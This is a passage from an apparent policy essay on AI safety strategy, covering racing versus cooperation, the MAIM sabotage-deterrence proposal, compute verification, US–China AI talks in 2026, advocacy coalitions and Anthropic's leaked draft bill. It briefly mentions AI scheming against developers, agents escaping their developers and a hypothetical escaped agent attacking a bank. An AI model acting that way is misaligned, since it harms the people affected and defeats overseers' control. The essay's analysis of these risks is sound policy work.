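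Another reader suspected that the two camps mainly disagree about whether permanent authoritarian rule or loss of control of AI is the greater danger. The case for racing depends on the answer, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 20% and cuts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 50% to 25%. Racing is then the better choice if authoritarian rule would be more than 60% as bad as losing control. If racing instead raises the chance of losing control to 50%, it is the better choice only if authoritarian rule would be more than 1.8 times as bad, and few people would rate authoritarian rule as worse than extinction.

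### Deterrence by sabotage

Both calculations assume that rivals would let the leader win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) say they think rivals would not. They point out that a state might lose control of its superintelligence, or might keep control and dominate everyone else. Either danger gives its rivals reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

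Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then have insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort it could use missiles. A government that expects this response has little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers are already in this position.

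Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, needs more cooperation than its name suggests. They want rivals to make clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses, and to agree not to fortify their data centres. The American and Soviet governments made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

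MAIM assumes that states can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising, partly because it slows both sides, but raises doubts about this assumption. Sabotage would probably only delay AI. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only option left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

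States may also attack by mistake, because a bid for superintelligence may look like any other large training run, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. If each of two states had a 5% chance each year of attacking because it wrongly concluded that the other was making such a bid, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. States that rely on deterrence therefore have a strong reason to want reliable information about each other, much as they would under an agreement.

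### Telling safety work from a bid for advantage

States often can't get that information just by watching each other. International relations scholars call the result a *security dilemma*. One state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a conflict. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, for example, whereas a tank can be used to defend a border or to cross it.

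Like a tank, a lot of AI safety work can both protect a state and threaten its rivals. A government that guards its best model against thieves also makes its project harder for other states to sabotage. Experts who test whether a model can break into power stations learn how to do it themselves. Better methods of controlling AI let a state trust it with more important jobs, including military ones.

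Suppose one state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is seeking dominance, and then sees the rival build a large, heavily guarded data centre. If a state seeking dominance would certainly build one, and a state that only wanted safety would build one 80% of the time, the observer learns almost nothing from the data centre, and its estimate should rise only to 24%.

Now suppose the rival can invite inspectors, and that a state seeking dominance would do so 10% of the time and a peaceful one 80% of the time. The chance that the rival is seeking dominance falls to 3% if it invites them and rises to 53% if it refuses. An invitation is reassuring because a state seeking dominance has far more to lose from inspection than a peaceful one. It would be much less reassuring if peaceful states also refused inspectors for fear of exposing their secrets.

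Comments by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, illustrate the dilemma. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Americans may well see these limits as a precaution, but Chinese officials could just as reasonably see them as an attempt to keep their country weak.

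### What inspectors could check

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty to halt AI would be "toothless" without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. To see what verification would involve, suppose that two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless they tell each other first. (Some existing models probably exceed this, so a real limit might be higher.)

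An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in practice it reaches perhaps 40% of that. A run at the limit would take roughly 32,000 of these chips three months. They would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years for the same run. Large runs are therefore hard to hide, and inspectors can start with the hardware.

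The inspectors' first task is to find out who has the chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could use factory records to trace each chip to a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose changes to the chips' built-in software that would reveal their location. For example, a chip could answer a coded signal from a server at a known place. If the reply arrived within a hundredth of a second, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This might reveal that a chip had gone to the wrong country, but it is too imprecise to detect a move across town.

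The count would miss chips that smugglers had already moved and chips from factories that the inspectors couldn't enter. The second gap may grow. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

Next, inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power lines and cooling equipment show roughly how much computing goes on inside. A state could build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long. A state that wanted to cheat might do better to spread the work over many small sites, which slows training but attracts less attention. Even at a known site, a photograph can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers'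 questions.

So inspectors would also have to check the work itself. The developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data it used. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of these intervals to see whether they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, inspectors who checked 60 would catch it about 95% of the time. But rerunning the work would expose the company's most valuable secrets to the inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI do the inspection on site and report only whether the developer had complied. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the AI inspector.

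People are the remaining source of information. Inspectors could interview staff, and states could promise to protect anyone who reported a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues count six largely independent approaches to verification, three of which rely on people. The others use security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. Using several approaches at once would help, because anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. However, Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices.

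Better training methods are the hardest thing to detect, since a few researchers can develop them with ordinary equipment. They also weaken any limit based on chips. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years about 1,200 chips could do what once took 32,000. The two states would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites. Verification could probably give them confidence about the largest projects for some years, but it would become more intrusive each year.

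### A treaty without inspectors

States have tried a major arms agreement without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A government that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

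The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't get access to the site to prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

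The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the view that a determined state can ignore a treaty nobody can check. Even a deadly accident did not expose the violation, which is a reason to doubt that an AI accident would reveal what an inspection would. An insider revealed far more than satellites had. The secrecy may also have helped to keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991.

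Yet the United States largely did what the convention required. It had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. Governments can keep an unverified promise to give up something they don't much want. They want advanced AI very much, so verification matters more for an AI agreement than it did for the convention.

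Verification may also be easier for AI than for biological weapons, at least for the largest projects. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, but a site running 32,000 chips is hard to hide. In 2001, however, the American government rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. AI companies could make almost the same argument.

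### Research that rivals can share

Rivals may worry that inspections will reveal too much, but they could reduce that worry by working out together how to inspect each other. American and Soviet scientists did this in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, when each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. In 1974 their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on how to verify it.

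*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of AI research would be safe enough for rival states to share. Sharing could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that also made AI more capable. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons may reveal what a government knows about those weapons. If two states build software together, one of them could plant a hidden weakness in it.

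Verification research and shared protocols, or agreed procedures, seem to carry less risk because neither does much to make a model more powerful. Two countries could, for example, agree on how to run a dangerous-capability test without showing each other the questions. Verification tools also have to satisfy both sides, so each side would want to examine them anyway. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, handled this by letting the observed country inspect the plane before it took off or supply a plane of its own.

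Bucknall and colleagues assess these areas' risks but not their benefits, so a low-risk project could still be a waste of time. Sharing can also be worthwhile when the risk is higher. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The lock made Soviet weapons safer to keep, but the Americans thought an accidental explosion was the greater danger.

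Whether the same is true of methods for controlling AI depends on the earlier dispute. Tegmark argues that a company expecting to lose the race would want its competitors to have any working method of control, because otherwise unaligned machines would take over. A supporter of the entente might agree about the risk of extinction but worry that the method would also give an autocrat an obedient superintelligence. Verification research is a good place to start because it avoids most of this argument.

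Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Their governments have cooperated much less. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Where diplomacy stands

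Contacts between the United States and China on AI became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides left chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

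Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These methods resemble the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

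The incident channel is the easier promise to keep. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, both governments would want Beijing to know that Washington hadn't ordered it. Neither has much reason to stay silent, unless the warning would reveal an embarrassing failure or a secret project. The military promise is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a foreign observer can't tell whether an officer chose a target or only approved a machine's choice. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

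Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out four guardrails for it on 30 November:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
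- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

So far these are aims, with no limit on what anyone may build and no penalty for a breach. The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification, but it concerns developers, so a government could apply it to every company in the country and still run a secret military project, which is what its rivals would fear most. The details of the British plan may achieve more. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting, and the prime minister offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If American and Chinese officials came to trust the same tests, they would at least have a common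 way to describe a dangerous model.

Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Tegmark recommends instead that countries regulate their own companies first and compare rules later. Waiting for agreement protects British companies from stricter rules than their competitors face, and it may produce standards that work across borders. But it makes British law depend on the United States and China, and if their talks stall, Britain could end up with neither a treaty nor a law.

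## What cooperation with critics and the public requires

Governments find it easier to regulate AI, or to sign a treaty about it, when their voters want them to. For most of its history, though, the AI safety community hardly spoke to voters. It relied on experts, donors and private meetings with policymakers, so it had few outside allies when it began to want public support.

### Why the community kept to itself

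Many people in the field feared that publicity would start a race, and Transformer accepts that this fear was reasonable. A warning that AI could become the most powerful technology in history may frighten the public, but it also gives ambitious people the idea of building it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the warning to a mass readership in 2014 and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

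Other reasons were more practical. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why so little of the research happened in universities. Until recently, most academics considered it "very fringe", in David Krueger's words, and public funders had little interest. Academic publishing was also slow for anyone who expected AGI within two years, since even the fastest conferences take about three months. So researchers posted their work on their own forums and took money from donors who shared their fears. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field.

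Working this way was fast, but outsiders scrutinised the work less. Language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods. Other critics compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to studies of ape language 50 years ago. They fear that researchers who expect rogue behaviour will be too ready to see it.

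The close ties also gave outsiders reasons for distrust. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came from frontier AI companies, and METR has also hired from funders and recruiters linked to effective altruism. Transformer's sources thought people mostly handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but the public has no way to check. Insularity was among the most common complaints in a survey of 17 prominent safety experts conducted in about 2024. One respondent, Daniel Filan, said people would suspect something was wrong if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies.

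The field also had few advocates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the ratio in American AI safety at about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023, the industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did.

Fear of starting a race was a good reason for keeping quiet when hardly anyone was trying to build AGI. That reason became much weaker after ChatGPT, because companies were then racing whether or not anyone warned the public. The main effect of staying silent was then that people heard about AI from someone else.

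### Present harms and extinction

Many researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as biased algorithms, mistreatment of workers and environmental damage, came to see the AI safety community as a rival, although the two groups might have been natural allies. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Critics replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected people whom AI was already hurting.

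*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the complaints that researchers of present harms and researchers of extinction risk have about each other. Researchers of present harms say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from current victims. They also distrust the extinction-risk community because it consists largely of highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds who claim to speak for humanity. Researchers of extinction risk say that their critics often mock their arguments without answering them. Some also think it is pointless to fix biased software while ignoring the loss of control.

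These stereotypes exaggerate the divide, but part of the disagreement is real. Many researchers of present harms think there is almost no chance of an uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future. They also tend to prioritize the people who are worst off, while extinction-risk researchers tend to count everyone who might be affected, including future generations. Neither side is likely to change its mind soon.

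The two sides can support the same law without agreeing on any of this. Bristow and colleagues point out that both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and already support many of the same proposals. The table shows how three policies could serve both sides.

| Policy | Use against present harms | Use against extreme risks | Likely dispute |
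|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns, such as software that keeps rejecting qualified applicants | Reveals near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test | Which incidents are serious enough to report |
| Outside testing | Finds bias and failures of privacy | Finds dangerous abilities | What testers should check first, and who may see the results |
| Liability | Compensates people whom a product has hurt | Makes it expensive to skip precautions | Whether a law must also stop releases in advance, since nobody can pay damages after extinction |

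Their aims conflict more over openness. An academic may need a downloadable model to study bias without a company's permission, while someone who fears bioweapons may want its developer to keep the weights private. The conflict is sharpest when one side can get what it wants by giving up something the other needs, as happened in Congress in 2026.

### Building a broad coalition

A broad coalition would include both kinds of researcher, along with unions, parents and people who don't want a data centre near their homes. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a populist advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks whoever has organised by then will shape the result. Fear of superintelligence has not drawn many protesters by itself. At most a couple of hundred people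 protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

British climate campaigners have shown that a coalition can help win legislation. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005, more than 100 organisations joined, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Parliament passed a binding climate law in 2008. But AI safety advocates start with less public agreement about the problem than those campaigners had. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* notes that most people already accepted by 2005 that climate change was a problem.

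Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement that campaigns on every AI issue will drop extinction risk as soon as it has to compromise. He describes a case that supports this worry in *The Flood*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft law that would have made the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI national and strengthened the federal centre that tests models. In exchange, it would have *preempted*, or overridden, many state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, responded with advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety measures.

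Leicht thinks the group had little choice, because its allies, child-safety groups and unions, would not give up state laws that protect them in return for rules about catastrophes. He accepts that the strategy was reasonable, since its supporters expected public concern to grow and bring a better offer. They may have been right, since Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that stronger state laws were on the way by October, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents.

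The advertisements are harder to defend than the decision to wait. A coalition can reject a bill and say openly that it would improve safety but that its drawbacks in other areas are too great. By attacking a politician who had offered much of what safety advocates wanted, the group gave others a reason to avoid the subject.

### Relying on experts

Leicht believes the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. Experts can also do things a crowd can't, such as working out what a test should measure or when a regulator should step in. Bad answers to those questions could make even a popular law useless.

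But the companies have experts too, and far better access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI was mostly approaching backbenchers. Still, a minister who hears mostly from companies is unlikely to lose votes for ignoring a safety researcher's advice. Experts may need public support for their advice to influence ministers, even if the public never reads it.

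### Warning people plainly

ControlAI avoids both the narrow channel and the broad list of causes by briefing lawmakers on extinction itself. Gabriel Alfour, who devised this plan, reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers by February 2026 and that 112 supported its campaign. (The group's figure of 279 lawmakers by March probably includes other countries, since one employee had met about 100 in Canada.)

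Of the 125 politicians who had signed by 5 May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Only about three people worked full-time on the campaign. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that relied on pressure from constituents, won over more parliamentarians but took five and a half years, so ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast. Two members of a group that works with ControlAI made this comparison, and they declare the conflict of interest.

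Alfour argues that the AI safety community has spent a decade avoiding this approach. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. He found that most had never heard the argument and cared once they did. When he explained this to people in the field, they nodded and proposed something else, such as more technical research or a campaign that didn't mention extinction. He calls this pattern "the Spectre". Each alternative is easy to defend, but together they let people keep their respectability and their friends at AI companies while lawmakers remain uninformed.

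One reader of Alfour's essay thought the results were much too weak to support such an accusation. By the reader's count, only 35 of the 650 MPs were signatories, and another motion on AI had attracted 33. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found just one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied on experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, which is the sort of technical work Alfour had dismissed as a distraction. Another reader argued that attention is enough to get a signature, but passing a law that costs companies a lot of money will take persuasion.

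Later events partly resolve these doubts. In their September letter to the prime minister, more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence, a much more specific demand than the original statement, though the government rejected it. ControlAI has shown that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to, but not yet that a direct warning can change the law. Its supporters may need allies with other concerns to achieve this.

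Alfour also defends plain warning as a matter of honesty. If people who fear extinction talk to politicians only about more respectable problems, they are hiding their reasons. ControlAI once campaigned against *deepfakes*, or convincing fake images and recordings. A critic accused it of exaggerating the problem to slow AI down, which Alfour denied. Whoever was right, safety advocates who adopt other people's causes risk this kind of suspicion, and allies who think they are only using the cause will not stay for long.

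### Does attention bring cooperation?

Ngo expects more people to join the safety coalition as AI improves and its dangers become clearer. The British campaign gives this some support, but people who agree about the danger can still want different things. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there. Berger wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but also to invest heavily in British AI so that the country doesn't depend on American and Chinese models. Those aims are compatible if the investment goes into specialised systems, but the campaign could help create another competitor if the money goes into frontier models.

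The British government had a similar difficulty. Attention had put AI on the agenda, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

Public attention can also turn violent. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people outside the field cheered it on social media. Transformer argues that an organised movement would give angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have led to little violence of this kind. That seems plausible, though a movement also has to be careful about what its leaders say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with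 its new head of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI companies' offices.

One reader of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* raised a more political objection to seeking attention in the United States, arguing that any prominent issue there will become partisan, however carefully advocates behave. Americans' party loyalties now line up with so many of their other loyalties that a new issue quickly becomes partisan too, and the voting system does little to prevent it. Advocates may therefore lose half the votes by seeking the prominence they need to pass a law.

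Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 senators and starts with 20 supporters in each party. If attention adds 12 supporters in each, the bill passes with 64. If attention adds 28 in one party and drives away 10 in the other, the bill gains a net 18 supporters but still fails with 58. So advocates should care where new support comes from as well as how much there is.

We can't tell from national polls whether this is happening. In a 2026 NBC News poll, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Seismic's 2025 poll, in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries, found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Neither finding shows whether Republicans and Democrats agree. A 60% majority for regulation might consist of 60% of each party, or of 90% of one and 30% of the other.

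AI did not yet seem to have split politicians and activists neatly by party. Obernolte and Trahan worked together across party lines, and Leicht describes the alliance against preemption as stretching from loyal Democrats to the populist right. Suspicion of the safety community also comes from both sides. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". On the right, Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack on Humans First, calls the movement's agenda "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". In Britain, according to Stan, the September letter's signatories ranged from the Labour left-winger John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The reader who predicted polarisation could reply that polarisation takes time.

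Money may speed it up. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that venture capitalists and AI executives fund to oppose regulation, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Its main opponent is Public First, a network with ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In 2026 the two networks fought over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First supported Alex Bores, an AI safety advocate. Leicht puts the spending on his behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start.

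One primary can't show what the money achieved, especially since Lasher might have won anyway. Leicht worries more about its effect on everyone watching. He says congressional leaders now encourage members to avoid taking a position on AI, because any race that receives AI money becomes a race about AI. He proposes spreading donations across many independent groups, so that Republicans, Democrats, populists and supporters of the technology industry can each hear the case from people they trust. If a single cluster of donors pays for everything, opponents can easily campaign against it. Leicht admits it is unattractive to worry so much about helping rich donors succeed, but he expects them to spend the money regardless.

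### A bill written without allies

In October 2026 Anthropic was at odds with the people most likely to support it. Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay those evaluators.

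The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, which made some allowance for people who worry about present harms. The angriest objections came from advocates who worry about catastrophes, a worry Anthropic says it shares.

They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after revising their earlier draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation had found that draft unacceptable because of preemption, but by October other advocates were treating the bill as the standard that other proposals had to beat. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would not need a licence. He expected them to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least troublesome checks.

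Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, Calvin pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. He thought the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law that overrides the states should at least be able to adapt. Under this draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

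Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said congressional offices had wanted the company's policy ideas written as a bill, and that the text didn't contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He said the damage thresholds came from California law but probably needed another look. He gave less ground on blocking models, saying he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse of such a large power.

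Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that governments could abuse the power but thought Cimino had missed the main point, which was that if a mistake might be irreversible, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. A company that might have to obey such an order is badly placed to decide on its own how hard the order should be to obtain, though Anthropic's caution is understandable because the executive branch had already acted against it.

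The argument continued into December, when Bullock wrote that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions. Amodei answered that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) adds that he said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He said that for a real bill he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. He also listed states where Anthropic had pushed for tougher laws than California's, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply trying to weaken regulation.

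His answer didn't satisfy everyone, and some people online asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law at all. Companies often draft legislation, and lawmakers had asked for this text, but Anthropic could have shown the draft to groups like Encode and LawAI before it went to Congress. They would probably still have disagreed about how easily the government should be able to block a model. But they could have pointed out what was missing from the court's instructions, and lawmakers would have received a text that somebody other than an AI company was willing to defend. Without such allies, Anthropic was still struggling to win support on 1 December, when Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside the company as "chilly".

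## When safety advocates should refuse to cooperate

The advocates who attacked Anthropic's draft bill in 2026 were criticising a company that much of the safety community had long treated as an ally. Scott Alexander made fun of such close ties in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, since two of its biggest research teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing most to make AI more powerful.

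Alexander judged the case for turning against AI companies "pretty slim", though he understood its appeal. Many people in the field thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it, and hostile regulation had more or less stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in America. But the companies paid for good safety research and gave their safety teams access to the newest models. Fighting them might also alienate the students and academics whom the field hoped to recruit. Companies on good terms with the field might agree to common rules, for example on publishing dangerous results.

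Alexander worried most that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt the ones most sensitive to shame. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the lead might pass to Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings of extinction irresponsible. Alexander asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He made up the dates and said the real gap might be thirty years.

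The length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose a careful company would run a 20% risk of disaster in 2040 and a careless one 30%, and that each extra year of safety research cuts the risk by a tenth. By 2044 the careless company's risk would have fallen to just under 20%, so the delay would make up for the carelessness. After thirty years, the risk would be about 1%. The comparison also assumes that the friendly companies will stay more careful than their rivals. Alexander doubted this, and thought Anthropic would probably go wrong eventually.

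### Cooperation and complicity

Being friendly to an AI company is different from cooperating with the rest of humanity. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that her company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run, and her colleagues ask her to keep quiet while they fix the problem. If she agrees, she is a good colleague, but the people who bear the risk lose their chance to object. Her loyalties to the company and to the public rarely conflict, because both benefit from a safeguard that works, but they do conflict when the company wants something the public would refuse if it knew.

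*Complicity* means contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. An employee can be complicit by building something dangerous, but also by improving the company's reputation, because outsiders who see careful people on the staff conclude that the company must be careful.

Ngo's *What just happened?* describes something like this. Paul Christiano's predictions about AI were often right, and Ngo thinks people took this, along with his general thoughtfulness, as evidence for OpenAI's strategy. Christiano reportedly objected to part of the strategy in private, but Ngo could find no public criticism from his time at OpenAI. Ngo accepts that employees seldom criticise their employers in public, but he expects public criticism from anyone who leads a movement and hopes to influence the world, because followers will otherwise mistake silence for approval.

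### The case for criticism

Ngo also blames the wider community for being too charitable. Its members tried to treat other people's failures as honest mistakes, and many were afraid to criticise anyone powerful. As a result, he argues, the community never established publicly who was fooling themselves and who was lying. It gave Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years.

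Safety advocates need to share their doubts about a company before they can jointly refuse to cooperate with it. Suppose ten researchers each suspect that a company has broken a promise, but each believes the other nine still trust it. None of them wants to be the only one to turn down its grants. If one states this suspicion openly and the others agree, all ten learn that they would not be acting alone, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

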